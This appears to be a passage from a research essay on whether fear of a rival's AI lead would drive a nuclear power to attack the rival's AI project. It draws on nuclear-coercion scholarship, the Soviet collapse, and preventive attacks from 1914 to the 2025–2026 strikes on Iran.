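B may also act before A has made any threat. Political scientists distinguish deterrence, persuading an opponent not to do something, from compellence, persuading it to do something it otherwise wouldn't, such as withdrawing its troops. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, report that both theory and evidence suggest compellence is harder. *Threading the Needle* quotes a 2021 warning by the American defence official Elbridge Colby that China could seize Taiwan and make the seizure too costly and risky for the US and its allies to reverse.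 If B seized territory from A in a similar way, A would need a stronger nuclear threat to make B leave than it might have needed to keep B out.

### The record of nuclear coercion

The political scientists Sechser and Fuhrmann, in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, ask whether nuclear weapons can coerce as well as deter. For a book published in 2017, they analysed more than 200 cases in which one state explicitly threatened another to make it change its behaviour. The 50 threats from states with nuclear weapons succeeded no more often than threats from states without them, and having a larger arsenal than the target didn't help either.

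Sechser and Fuhrmann think nuclear threats of this kind are rarely credible. The state making the demand seldom has a major interest at stake, it can usually get what it wants with conventional forces, and other countries would punish it severely for using a nuclear weapon. Of the nineteen possible cases of nuclear blackmail they examined, only about half a dozen involved a nuclear threat meant to change the status quo, and most of those failed. They accept that such threats worked in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and in the Soviet Union's border conflict with China in 1969, though they call the Soviet success "feeble".

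Kroenig disagrees, arguing that the state with more nuclear weapons is more likely to win a crisis between nuclear powers. But Logan re-examined both sides' statistical models and found little sign that the nuclear balance affected the outcome of crises, according to *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority Brinkmanship Theory*. Beardsley criticizes Sechser and Fuhrmann's method in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews of their book. Ambitious states and states in dangerous regions are more likely to build nuclear weapons, Beardsley points out, which could bias the comparison. Beardsley also questions how they decided which state was the challenger in each crisis.

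The strongest dissent comes from Downes and Glaser, who reject both camps. They object that most of the cases in these statistical studies contain no nuclear threat, so the studies cannot show whether nuclear threats work. Sechser and Fuhrmann acknowledge this about their own statistics. Downes and Glaser find only ten nuclear threats since 1945 that were meant to compel, and they count 30% as successes. The plausible successes they identify are the American threat to Japan in 1945, the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969, and the Cuban missile crisis, in which each side got some of what it wanted. A 30% success rate is much less discouraging than a handful of successes in fifty threats would be.

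Downes and Glaser also think success rates are misleading because states choose which disputes to enter. A government that expects to lose will usually back down early, so the disputes that become crises tend to be between states that are about equally determined and capable. Nuclear states may also demand more in a dispute. If nuclear and non-nuclear states each won half their disputes, nuclear weapons would seem to make no difference, even if the nuclear states had demanded whole provinces and the others only fishing rights.

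### From making demands to resisting them

Sechser and Fuhrmann studied states that wanted something from others, whereas A would mostly be trying to stop B from taking something. In *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, Ruiz and Preble (2026) argue that deterrence and compellence need different weapons and different degrees of resolve, and that success at one does not carry over to the other. The poor record of nuclear blackmail is therefore weak evidence of how well an arsenal helps a state resist pressure.

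Sechser and Fuhrmann attribute the poor record of nuclear threats to the fact that the state making them usually has little at stake and good conventional options. A's threats might be more likely to work, because a state that B was about to dominate would have a lot at stake and few conventional options. They accept that nuclear weapons could provide leverage under such conditions, but consider those conditions exceedingly rare. Downes and Glaser would add that A has no nuclear advantage over B, which makes its threats less believable.

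However, B would choose most of the disputes. It could estimate how much pressure might lead A to risk nuclear war and stay below that level, so most of the pressure A experienced would be the kind its arsenal couldn't stop. The same selection problem complicates the historical record.

The research gives A less reason to fear B's own nuclear weapons. Downes and Glaser do not think having more warheads matters when both states have large forces that would survive a first strike. As long as A keeps such a force, B could dominate A only by non-nuclear means.

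### The Soviet collapse, 1989–91

The Soviet Union is the closest historical test of what a nuclear power does when it loses almost everything but its arsenal. Between 1989 and 1991 it lost its alliance and its standing as an economic rival to the US, then broke up, without starting a preventive war.

The Soviet Union's decline had begun much earlier. *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2000) shows that Soviet growth slowed steadily after 1960 and worsened suddenly in the mid-1970s. The Soviet economy peaked at 57% of the size of America's in 1970, according to a CIA estimate that critics consider far too generous. In the decade before Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet economy.

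Soviet leaders were reluctant to use force even before Gorbachev. In December 1981 the opposition movement Solidarity threatened Communist rule in Poland, and Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told the Politburo that Soviet troops would stay out even if Solidarity took control. One of his reasons was that the West might impose "very burdensome" sanctions. Trachtenberg (2014) concludes in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* that the leadership was prepared to lose Poland. The historian Mark Kramer called Andropov's remark an anomaly, and it was never tested, because Poland's own government imposed martial law a few days later.

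*Ideology and the Cold War* (Wohlforth, 2000) quotes Gorbachev telling the Politburo in 1986 that another round of the arms race would be "beyond our capabilities" and that the Soviet Union would lose it. By November 1989 East Germany was almost bankrupt and needed new Western loans, which it would have lost if Moscow had used force. That December, two years before the Soviet Union dissolved, Gorbachev met President George H. W. Bush in Malta. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2009), a research organisation in Washington, show that Bush realised Gorbachev was offering "an arms race in reverse".

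One reading is that fear of dominance does not make a nuclear state attack. Wohlforth lists three ways Moscow could have responded to its decline: lash out, try to preserve the status quo, or make concessions abroad while it rebuilt at home. He considers preventive war "not an option" for a rational state that knows it is much weaker than its rival, especially in a nuclear world. Even conservatives and many military leaders seem to have agreed that the country could not sustain its foreign policy for long. They argued mostly about the timing and terms of the retreat.

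The arsenal may have made that retreat easier, as the nuclear revolution argument predicts. *Pushing and pulling*, an article on how nuclear weapons and the West changed Soviet policy, argues that nuclear weapons freed the Soviet Union from the fear of invasion. Brooks and Wohlforth similarly think the weapons gave the country a "margin of safety" that helped many people accept the retreat.

The other reading is that the Soviet case was too different from an AI race for us to learn much from it. The Soviet economy was failing mainly for internal reasons, so Gorbachev could hope to repair it with reform and Western trade. But reform could not close the gap between A and B while B's AI was widening it every month, and A would know which datacentres were causing it. The Soviet decline was also slow enough for Gorbachev to try modest reforms first and turn to a deeper retreat only after they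 had failed, whereas A might not have time for a second attempt.

Western governments also worked to reassure Moscow. In *NATO Expansion*, Savranskaya and Blanton (2017) describe "a cascade of assurances about Soviet security" from Western leaders during German unification in 1990 and 1991. They think these assurances support later Russian complaints about NATO's enlargement. A working paper from Germany's Federal Academy for Security Policy (BAKS 2018) says this interpretation has little basis in fact. Whether Soviet leaders felt safe enough to withdraw matters more for A's decision than whether the West made a binding promise.

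Reassurance cannot explain all of the Soviet restraint. The Politburo ruled out sending troops to Poland about nine years before the assurances came, when relations with the West were hostile. It is harder to dismiss the difference in speed and the fact that there was no single American project Moscow could have destroyed to save itself.

Some people also doubt that decline explains Soviet behaviour at all. Rorotoko's *The Cold War* (2026) points out that the Soviet Union had been roughly equal to the US militarily since the early 1970s, and that Soviet-backed Communism had expanded when Moscow was weaker. If Moscow was free to choose, the peaceful outcome may have depended on Gorbachev, and another leader with the same arsenal might have chosen differently. Andropov's position on Poland suggests that Soviet restraint did not depend on Gorbachev alone, but refusing to invade Poland was much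 easier than accepting the end of the Soviet Union.

The case is also a better guide to an attack by China or Russia than to one by the US. The Soviet Union was the weaker challenger, as China or Russia would be if the US led in AI. Copeland expects major wars to start when a dominant military power is about to decline, which is closer to the position of a US losing its lead to China.

Thousands of nuclear weapons did not save the Soviet alliance, economy or state, which supports the dominance view's claim that a nuclear power can have good reason to fear such losses. But the Soviet Union suffered them all without attacking the West, which counts against the claim that this fear leads a state to attack. If Soviet leaders also doubted that their arsenal would survive a first strike, as Long's account of the 1980s suggests, then neither fear of disarmament nor fear of wider dominance was enough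 to make them attack.

### What a threat of retaliation could cover

A nuclear arsenal protects a state least against economic dominance. A has nothing to retaliate for if B grows faster, and deliberate economic pressure is almost as hard to deter. Andropov worried about Western sanctions despite the Soviet arsenal. B would probably believe a nuclear threat from A only if the pressure had begun to kill large numbers of people, for example through a blockade that cut off most of A's food and fuel, and by then the two countries would be close to war.

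Cyberattacks vary much more in the harm they do. B would not believe a threat of nuclear retaliation for a brief disruption. It might believe the threat if the attack would leave much of A without power and water for weeks and kill thousands of people, or if it would disable the command of A's nuclear forces. A would also have to be confident that B was responsible, and B's AI might make that difficult.

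B's hidden access to A's power grid is a harder problem. A could try to deter B from using it to cause a catastrophe, but making B remove it would require compellence. A might therefore have to live with the vulnerability, perhaps while keeping similar access to B's grid.

If B interfered in A's politics only through propaganda, leaks or money for the opposition, almost no level of harm would make a nuclear threat from A believable. A's leaders would be threatening to get their own country destroyed to stay in office. They might mean it if they expected to be killed after losing power, but B could reasonably doubt that A's officers would obey an order to launch. The threat would be much more believable if B sent troops to help overthrow the government, since that is close to an invasion.

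The Soviet nuclear arsenal preserved much of the country's rank for Russia but did not keep the Communist Party in power. Budjeryn (2026), in *Structure amid change*, notes that Russia became the Soviet Union's only nuclear successor, kept its strategic parity with the US and took over its seat on the UN Security Council.

As long as A's deterrent works, it roughly limits how much B's dominance can harm A. A could still suffer slower growth, lost influence, frequent minor sabotage and perhaps a change of government, but B would take an enormous risk if it tried to starve A's population or destroy its infrastructure. Dominance should therefore harm the country as a whole much less than disarmament would, even if the leaders deciding whether to attack would see their own fall as almost as bad as disarmament.

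### What would settle the question

Researchers could reverse Sechser and Fuhrmann's question and ask whether states with nuclear weapons give in to non-nuclear demands less often than similar states without them. If they do, their arsenals probably protect them from more than invasion. The main difficulty would be counting the demands that nobody made because the target had nuclear weapons. Researchers would need evidence from government archives about options that leaders considered and rejected.

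Soviet records could help explain Soviet restraint in 1989–91. If Politburo members argued that they could safely give up Eastern Europe because nobody would attack a nuclear power, a Chinese or Russian government that trusted its deterrent might accept second place in AI for the same reason. If they hardly mentioned the arsenal and talked mainly about debt, sanctions and the hope of recovery, the case would be much weaker evidence of how a state that saw no prospect of recovering would act.

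Governments could also state what they would retaliate for, but they have an incentive to exaggerate. Private assessments by Chinese or Russian officials would be better evidence if they identified which American pressures their arsenals would not deter. They would still not show whether leaders would start a war over those pressures, because no nuclear power has yet faced the threat of being quickly subordinated through a single foreign project that it could destroy.

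## Whether a state would see its deterrent failing, and what it could do instead of attacking

Fear of disarmament gives A a reason to attack B's AI project only if A's leaders think they are likely to lose their deterrent, notice the danger while an attack could still prevent it, and have no easier way to protect their missiles.

### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Pimpale argues that the main obstacle to a disarming strike on A has been cost rather than physics. In one example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so A can add missiles more cheaply than B can stop them. If AI did most of the engineering, B's interceptor might cost only $100,000, and B would have the cost advantage.

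B could then afford radar satellites that spot the wakes of moving submarines, and underwater drones that follow the submarines. According to Pimpale, it might also put about 100,000 interceptors into orbit. Pimpale notes that the US now has only 44 interceptors, each with an accuracy of 55%. None of this requires superintelligence. Pimpale expects AI to be good enough by the mid-2030s, and thinks a country with a large enough lead could break out in two to five years.

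Pimpale's estimate that costs will fall by a factor of ten is somewhat doubtful. Pimpale cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and administration make up roughly half to 70% of spending. Even if AI did all of that work for free, total costs would only fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold saving would also require production costs to fall by at least two thirds. Pimpale does expect parts to become cheaper, because much of their price pays for design and testing.

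Fearon argues the opposite in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He thinks B could never be confident of success, because a disarming strike involves thousands of uncertain steps that B cannot test in the real world. Even if B had an independent 99.9% chance of destroying each of 300 weapons, there would be a 26% chance that at least one survived.

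B's missile defences might stop a surviving missile, but A could deliver its weapons in other ways. Fearon suggests that A could smuggle small nuclear devices into B's territory in advance, or release underwater drones near B's ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025), in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, also expect deterrence to survive, and note that some countermeasures are simple. A could hang nets over its roads, build dummy launchers, or drive the real ones faster so that B had to search a larger area. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that he is least certain about cyberattacks on the networks that carry launch orders. But even if B cut A's leaders off from their forces, those forces might still retaliate. British submarines, for example,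 carry a letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to fire if an attack has destroyed the country.

The two sides of the debate disagree mainly about which state would adapt faster. Pimpale thinks B's better AI would let it overcome A's countermeasures faster than A could develop new ones. Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani think A has the easier task, because it only has to keep some of its weapons safe and many ways of doing that don't require advanced AI. Edward Geist of RAND argues that AI may even help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises his view as AI becoming a "fog of war machine".

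Fearon's argument seems stronger against the AI that Pimpale describes, which works like a very fast and capable engineer, than against superintelligence. Fearon thinks it is pointless to discuss policy if AI can do anything that physics allows, and he accepts that an AI capable of controlling people's minds could defeat deterrence. Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours that a very rapid improvement in AI could change the answer.

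### How many surviving weapons are enough?

A might still have a deterrent after losing most of its weapons. According to Winter-Levy's interview with 80,000 Hours, most academics think the US would gain little from destroying 90% of Russia's or China's arsenal, because the remaining 10% could still devastate it. American policy has long reflected a different view, called damage limitation, that losing two cities is much better than losing twenty. By that standard, B would gain something from every extra weapon it could destroy.

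Even a small nuclear arsenal can protect a weak state. Fearon notes that North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that a country with a large technological lead could probably carry out a disarming strike, but could not be certain enough of success to justify the risk.

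A can't rely on B being this cautious. Pimpale thinks authoritarian governments, or countries already at war, might be more willing to lose a city or two. A might even give in without a fight if B showed convincingly that A's weapons would not survive an attack.

### Acting on a mistaken belief

A's leaders would act on their own estimate of the danger, even if it was poor. Karl Mueller of RAND argues in the same collection as Fearon that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than how fast it is actually improving. Those beliefs could change before any submarine was in danger. Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that a state could lose confidence in its ability to retaliate if an adversary has AI that can reliably find submarines.

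B would also need much more confidence than A before acting. B should not launch a disarming strike unless it is almost sure of success, and Lalwani doubts that an American president would simply believe an AI that claimed to have found all of China's weapons. For A, in the earlier illustration, a 14% chance of disarmament was enough to justify a missile strike on B's project. A might therefore start a war to prevent an attack that B would never have been confident enough to launch.

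The US made a similar mistake about its own vulnerability in the late 1970s, but it responded by buying more weapons rather than bombing Soviet missile factories. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) describes how a Soviet programme to modernise its missiles made Americans feel increasingly vulnerable, and how the US launched a massive military build-up largely in response. In a passage quoted by the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, Podvig concluded from the Soviet evidence that the programme could not have seriously threatened American strategic forces.

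Uncertainty could also make A more cautious. Winter-Levy points out that governments know what nuclear war looks like, but have little idea how bad life would be after a rival won the race to AGI.

### What A could see in time

A would probably see signs of danger at several stages, but the early signs would tell it little about B's military plans.

| Sign | Could A see it? | What A would learn |
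|---|---|---|
| New datacentres and power plants | Yes | B has more computing power, but its purpose is unclear |
| More capable AI | Partly, through spies and public models | B may soon be able to develop weapons faster |
| Better analysis of intelligence that B already collects | Hardly at all | Probably nothing until B uses or reveals it |
| New radar satellites, underwater drones and interceptors | Mostly, unless B disguises them | B is building equipment that could help disarm A |

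A rival's use of computing power is especially hard to interpret. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, writes in the RAND and Perry World House collection that outsiders probably can't tell from visible signs alone whether a datacentre is doing civilian or military work. Inspections and agreed records of how each country uses its chips might help, but states would have to negotiate them first.

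Better software could threaten a state's deterrent without any visible construction. Winter-Levy says the US probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. If AI suddenly let them find Chinese mobile launchers in that data, China might not know. A fleet of underwater drones or a large missile defence system would be much harder to hide. Pimpale warns that B might still try to hide physical weapons, for instance by disguising orbital nuclear weapons as datacentres in space.

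If A waited until it saw new sensors and interceptors, attacking B's AI project might no longer help much. Pimpale argues that a state has to act early against an AI gap, because once the lead is large enough, its rival will already have trained the AI it needs. A could still slow B down by destroying the computers that run this AI, but B would probably have copies of the model elsewhere. A might then do better to interfere with the satellites.

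If A attacked as soon as it saw large datacentres, it would risk war years before B could threaten its submarines, and B might be building the datacentres entirely for business. A would probably wait if it expected the danger to come from new hardware. Fearon notes that even brilliant weapon designs aren't useful until factories have built the weapons and the military has trained with them, and Pimpale's two to five years would give A time to improve its own defences.

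Waiting makes less sense if A mainly fears better software, because it might never get a clearer warning. But an early attack would also be hard to time, since A could not tell whether the danger was a month or ten years away. A would have to attack on suspicion or keep its forces secure at all times.

### Cheaper remedies and their dangers

A has several ways to protect its deterrent without attacking B, and some would take effect quickly. Pimpale notes that in peacetime Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, where B could easily find them. Sending some out on patrol would make a surprise attack much harder and would not require A to build anything new.

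Building more missiles takes longer, but it currently favours the side trying to keep its deterrent. The US is considering a missile defence system that could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and Winter-Levy says it might stop North Korea's missiles but definitely not Russia's. That advantage could disappear if Pimpale's cheap interceptors became possible, because 100 new missiles would cost A $100 million and 100 interceptors would cost B $10 million. Decoys might restore A's advantage. If A could make a convincing decoy for $10,000 and B fired a $100,000 interceptor at each one, B would spend ten times as much as A. But B's AI might learn to recognise the decoys, and A would then have to keep improving them.

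Moving and hiding launchers is fairly cheap but increases the risk of accidents. Launchers that drive faster are more likely to crash. Winter-Levy and Lalwani warn that if crews use their radios less so that B cannot find them, A may have to let lower-ranking officers decide when to fire.

A quicker launch posture might be the cheapest remedy, but also the most dangerous. A could plan to fire as soon as its radars and satellites indicated an attack, before any warhead landed, but early-warning systems have given several false alarms. A could also automate part of the launch decision, which Rendall and colleagues think might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. If this posture added a 0.2% chance of accidental nuclear war each year, the total added risk over 20 years would be about 4%, close to the 5% in the earlier example of a missile strike. If A used the posture for only three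 years while it built safer forces, the added risk would be 0.6%.

A treaty limiting satellites, interceptors or the military use of computing power would be safer for both sides. Pimpale doubts that B would agree, because only the state that is behind would benefit. But B might have a reason to accept limits if its rival would otherwise be ready to launch at the first alarm.

For A, these remedies compare well with attacking. An attack would probably delay B's project without ending it, so A would still need a more secure arsenal afterwards and would have made an enemy of B. Even a modest improvement in A's forces can lower the chance of disarmament enough that attacking is no longer worthwhile. Attacking first makes most sense if the remedies would take too long or be almost as dangerous as war. The remedies would also address only disarmament, so A would remain exposed to B's economic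 and political power.

### How the Soviet Union protected its deterrent

The Soviet Union had a milder version of A's problem from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the US became better at counterforce, meaning attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces. Winter-Levy cites research by Austin Long and Brendan Green, who found that the US Navy was unusually good at tracking Soviet submarines during parts of this period. The submarines were noisy, and many had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open ocean. According to Pimpale, a secret American study in 1983 suggested that the new MX missile might, under generous assumptions, destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. That year Ronald Reagan also announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shield the US from nuclear missiles.

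Such weaknesses may help explain the Soviet insecurity that Long described. According to H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11*, Green argues more broadly in *The Revolution that Failed* that a nuclear stalemate is much more fragile than the theory of the nuclear revolution assumes, so states have good reasons to keep competing for an advantage.

Moscow mainly tried to make its forces harder to destroy. It built quieter submarines and kept many of them in protected waters close to home. In the 1980s it began to deploy long-range missiles on trucks and trains. It also built Perimeter, the "dead hand" system designed to trigger retaliation automatically if it detected signs that an attack had destroyed the Soviet leadership. Perimeter reduced what the US could gain by killing Soviet leaders in a first strike, but it also created a risk that a technical error would lead to nuclear war.

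Mikhail Gorbachev tried to limit SDI through diplomacy. At Reykjavik in 1986 he offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if Reagan would confine SDI research to the laboratory, but Reagan refused. The US and the Soviet Union signed the START I arms control treaty in 1991. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the US used the negotiations to tip the nuclear balance in its favor, and that the treaty reflected Washington's idea of stability far more than Moscow's. Soviet leaders accepted the treaty and did not go to war, but their experience means that A could not assume a treaty with a stronger rival would make its deterrent safer.

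Russia has responded to later American missile defences in a similar way. *Red Glare* (Long, 2018) recounts how Vladimir Putin revealed several new nuclear delivery systems in March 2018, which some observers called "crazy" or "Dr. Strangelove weapons". Russia was again trying to get past American defences rather than destroy the projects behind them.

The Soviet case suggests that a nuclear power can worry about its deterrent for years and still prefer remedies to preventive attack. But arms build-ups can have causes other than that worry. In a *Book Review Roundtable* on Green's book, Scott Sagan argues for giving more weight to bureaucratic interests, and Jayita Sarkar points to the defence industry's influence on the American arsenal. Similar pressures may have shaped some Soviet programmes. There is also no way to know what Moscow would have done if its remedies had failed, and it is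 unclear how close they came to failing. Winter-Levy says the US Navy's advantage in tracking submarines was never large enough for a disarming first strike, but Pimpale reports that in the 1980s many in the US believed the country was close to being able to carry one out.

### If the danger grew faster

The Soviet Union had many years to improve its submarines and missiles, but A might have only a few. In two to five years A could disperse its launchers, build decoys and shorten the time it needed to fire, but it would struggle to build a new submarine fleet. If the danger came from better software, A might not know that it needed to hurry. With less time, A would rely more on the quickest remedies, including dangerous ones such as automatic retaliation, and it might do so well before it considered bombing B.

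SDI is probably the closest parallel to an AI project that the Soviet Union faced, since a single American research programme seemed to threaten the value of Soviet missiles. But a working shield was many years away, and the Soviet Union could look for ways around each part as the Americans built it. AI could help B design sensors, interceptors and cyberweapons all at once, and then improve them when A responded. If A expected to fall further behind with every attempt to catch up, it would have a stronger reason to attack the AI project itself. A would have to reach that conclusion early, while B's AI was unfinished and A had the least evidence of what it could do.

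## What past preventive attacks were meant to prevent

There is no public record of a state attacking a rival's AI project to stop it from becoming too powerful. But governments have often considered attacking a rising rival, and some have done it. The table lists the main cases since 1914 and which of three views about attacks on AI projects each case best supports: that only fear of disarmament would lead to an attack, that fear of dominance would be enough, or that governments would hold back whatever they feared.

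| Case | What leaders feared | Nuclear-armed target? | What happened | View it best supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914 | Russia's growing army and economy | No | Germany went to war and lost | Dominance |
| Japan, 1941 | Running out of oil | No | Japan attacked and lost | Dominance |
| US and Soviet Union, 1945–54 | Soviet ability to destroy American cities | From 1949 | No attack | Holding back |
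| US and China, 1963–64 | Chinese influence in Asia | Not until October 1964 | No attack | Holding back, or disarmament |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | A hostile neighbour with a growing arsenal | Yes | Threats, then talks | Holding back, or disarmament |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Nuclear destruction | No | Israel destroyed a reactor | None clearly |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | Nuclear destruction | No | Israel destroyed a reactor | None clearly |
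| Israel, the US and Iran, 2025 | An Iranian bomb, and missiles | No | Heavy damage to nuclear sites | None clearly |
| Israel, the US and Iran, 2026 | The same, plus Iran's regional power | No | A much wider war | Dominance, weakly |

### Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941

Germany had perhaps the best army in Europe in 1914, but its leaders expected Russia to overtake them. Russia planned to finish a large expansion of its army by about 1917, and French loans were paying for railways that would let it mobilise faster. That spring the chief of the German general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told the foreign minister that Germany could still beat its enemies but might not be able to in two or three years, and that the government should bring about a war soon. (This comes from the minister's later recollection.)

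Copeland uses 1914 as a leading example of his theory that expected decline causes major wars. He argues that the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted a major war and spent July arranging for Russia to get the blame. Many historians think he was instead gambling that Austria-Hungary could crush Serbia while Russia stood aside, or that Britain would at least stay neutral. On the night of 29 July he sent telegrams urging Vienna to accept mediation. Copeland thinks these were for show, but his critics think Bethmann Hollweg was trying to pull back after learning that Britain would probably fight. If the critics are right, fear of decline made German leaders take bigger risks in a crisis, which is roughly what Copeland expects of nuclear powers.

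Japan's fear was more plainly economic. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the US froze Japanese assets, and the freeze soon became an oil embargo. Japan bought about 80% of its oil from the US and had roughly two years' supply in storage. The US had also begun a naval expansion that Japan could not match. In November the prime minister, Hideki Tojo, told a conference attended by the emperor that Japan risked becoming a "third-class nation" within two or three years if it did nothing. A month later Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies, though many Japanese leaders doubted that they could win a long war.

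Neither Germany nor Japan had a nuclear deterrent, so falling behind also meant becoming easier to defeat. One could argue that only fear of disarmament leads to an attack, and that a nuclear-armed Germany would have let Russia grow. This argument is weaker for Japan, because even with nuclear weapons it would have run out of oil and had to choose between giving up its conquests in China, as Washington demanded, and taking oil by force. Japan is therefore better evidence for the dominance view, although nobody knows whether it would have attacked a nuclear-armed United States.

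Japan seized the oil it needed and attacked the fleet that stood in the way, rather than trying to destroy the American shipyards that were about to leave it outnumbered. China, faced with an American lead in AI, could make a similar choice over Taiwan.

### American and Soviet decisions not to attack

Until 1949 only the US had nuclear weapons, and some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before that changed. Calls for preventive war continued after the first Soviet test. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech that the US should be willing to start a war for the sake of peace, and the Truman administration disowned him. Earlier that year NSC-68, a major review of American strategy, had rejected a surprise attack on the grounds that it probably would not make Moscow surrender and that many Americans would find it repugnant. Eisenhower, in the 1953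 memo to Dulles that Powell quotes, wondered whether duty to future generations might require the US to start a war at the best available moment. By the end of 1954 his administration had formally ruled out preventive war.

Most advocates of preventive war feared that the Soviet Union would become able to destroy American cities. Some Americans had a separate fear that it would disarm the US. In 1954 Wohlstetter and his colleagues at RAND warned that a surprise attack could destroy many American bombers on their overseas bases. The air force responded by changing how it used those bases.

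China's bomb was a much smaller danger to the US. Even so, Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that President Kennedy seriously considered using force to stop it. The options included attacking Chinese nuclear facilities with tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to the mainland. In 1963 Kennedy's envoy sounded out Khrushchev about joint action, but Khrushchev was not interested. In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the next month.

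The US considered attacking China's nuclear programme even though a few Chinese bombs could not have threatened an American arsenal of many thousands. American officials worried mainly that the bomb would raise Beijing's prestige and frighten its neighbours, which was closer to a fear of dominance, or at least of losing influence. Such a fear can therefore lead a state to consider an attack even when its own deterrent is secure. But the US judged an attack too risky and did not carry one out, although China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A 1964 State Department study concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risk. Someone in Washington could make the same argument today about a modest Chinese lead in AI, though not about superintelligence.

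The Soviet Union's confrontation with China in 1969 is probably the closest parallel to an attack by one nuclear power on another's AI project. Fuhrmann writes that Moscow seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities after fighting broke out on the border in March. China had been testing nuclear weapons for nearly five years by then, but its arsenal was small and it had few ways of reaching Soviet cities. In August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the US would react to such a strike. The Americans made clear that they opposed it. China agreed to border talks, which began in October.

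China's arsenal did not endanger Moscow's, so fear of disarmament cannot explain the Soviet threat to attack China. Soviet leaders were worried about a hostile neighbour that claimed some of their territory and was becoming harder to coerce every year. They may also have been bluffing, since the threat helped bring China to negotiate, and a state that only wanted talks would have acted in much the same way. If the threat was real, it shows that a secure nuclear power can prepare to attack a weaker one, but not that it would carry out the attack.

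### Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, before it had started operating. The prime minister, Menachem Begin, said afterwards that Saddam Hussein would have built three, four or five bombs, and that "this country and this people would have been lost". Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, so Begin had some reason to take the danger seriously. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful use and international inspectors were monitoring it, but these safeguards did little to reassure Israel.

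Most experts believe Israel already had nuclear weapons in 1981. Begin would probably have attacked even if he had been guaranteed that they would survive anything Iraq built. He feared that a few bombs could destroy a small country, which retaliation would not bring back, and he did not trust deterrence to work on Saddam. Under the test of motive this would count as fear of dominance, but Begin was not worried about Iraq's economy or influence. A government could have a similar fear about AI if it believed a rival would use an AI-designed weapon despite the certainty of nuclear retaliation.

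In the short term, the raid succeeded for Israel, destroying the reactor without a war following. It killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian. Researchers still argue about the longer-term effect, partly because Iraq went on to pursue the bomb in secret. Fuhrmann notes that when the US bombed Iraq's nuclear facilities in 1991, it missed some because it did not know they existed or where they were.

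In 2007 Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked George W. Bush to bomb a reactor that Syria was building at al Kibar with North Korean help. Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused, because attacking a country without warning or public justification "would create severe blowback". Israel had much more to fear from a Syrian nuclear weapon than the United States did, and it bombed the reactor that September. Syria bulldozed the site and did not retaliate, and few foreign leaders complained.

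### The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (Danon, 2025) gave the UN Security Council an explanation by Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar. Sa'ar wrote that Iran had accelerated its secret work on a nuclear weapon and planned to build 10,000 ballistic missiles within three years. He called the attack "the last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon.

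The US bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June 2025. In the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (2025), American diplomats said the aim was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium and stop it from obtaining and using a nuclear weapon. They described the operation as "directed solely against the Iranian nuclear programme".

Governments write such letters to justify an attack as self-defence, so they have a reason to exaggerate how near the danger is. Sa'ar called the threat imminent and said that Israel also wanted to thwart Iranian missile and proxy attacks. But Iran had not yet built the weapon, so the attack was preventive by RAND's definition. Israeli officials had disagreed about how bad an Iranian bomb would be. Fuhrmann cites Tamir Pardo, then head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, who argued in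 2011 that such a bomb would not necessarily threaten Israel's existence.

The second attack had much broader aims. *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran's Nuclear Program*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists four military objectives that Trump announced on 28 February 2026: preventing Iran from acquiring a nuclear weapon, destroying its missiles and missile factories, weakening the armed groups it supports abroad, and annihilating its navy. Trump also hoped that Iranians would overthrow their government. Israel's main justification was still survival. Meletis (2026), in *At the UN the attack on Iran*, reports that the US and Israeli letters to the Security Council cited a threat to Israel's existence.

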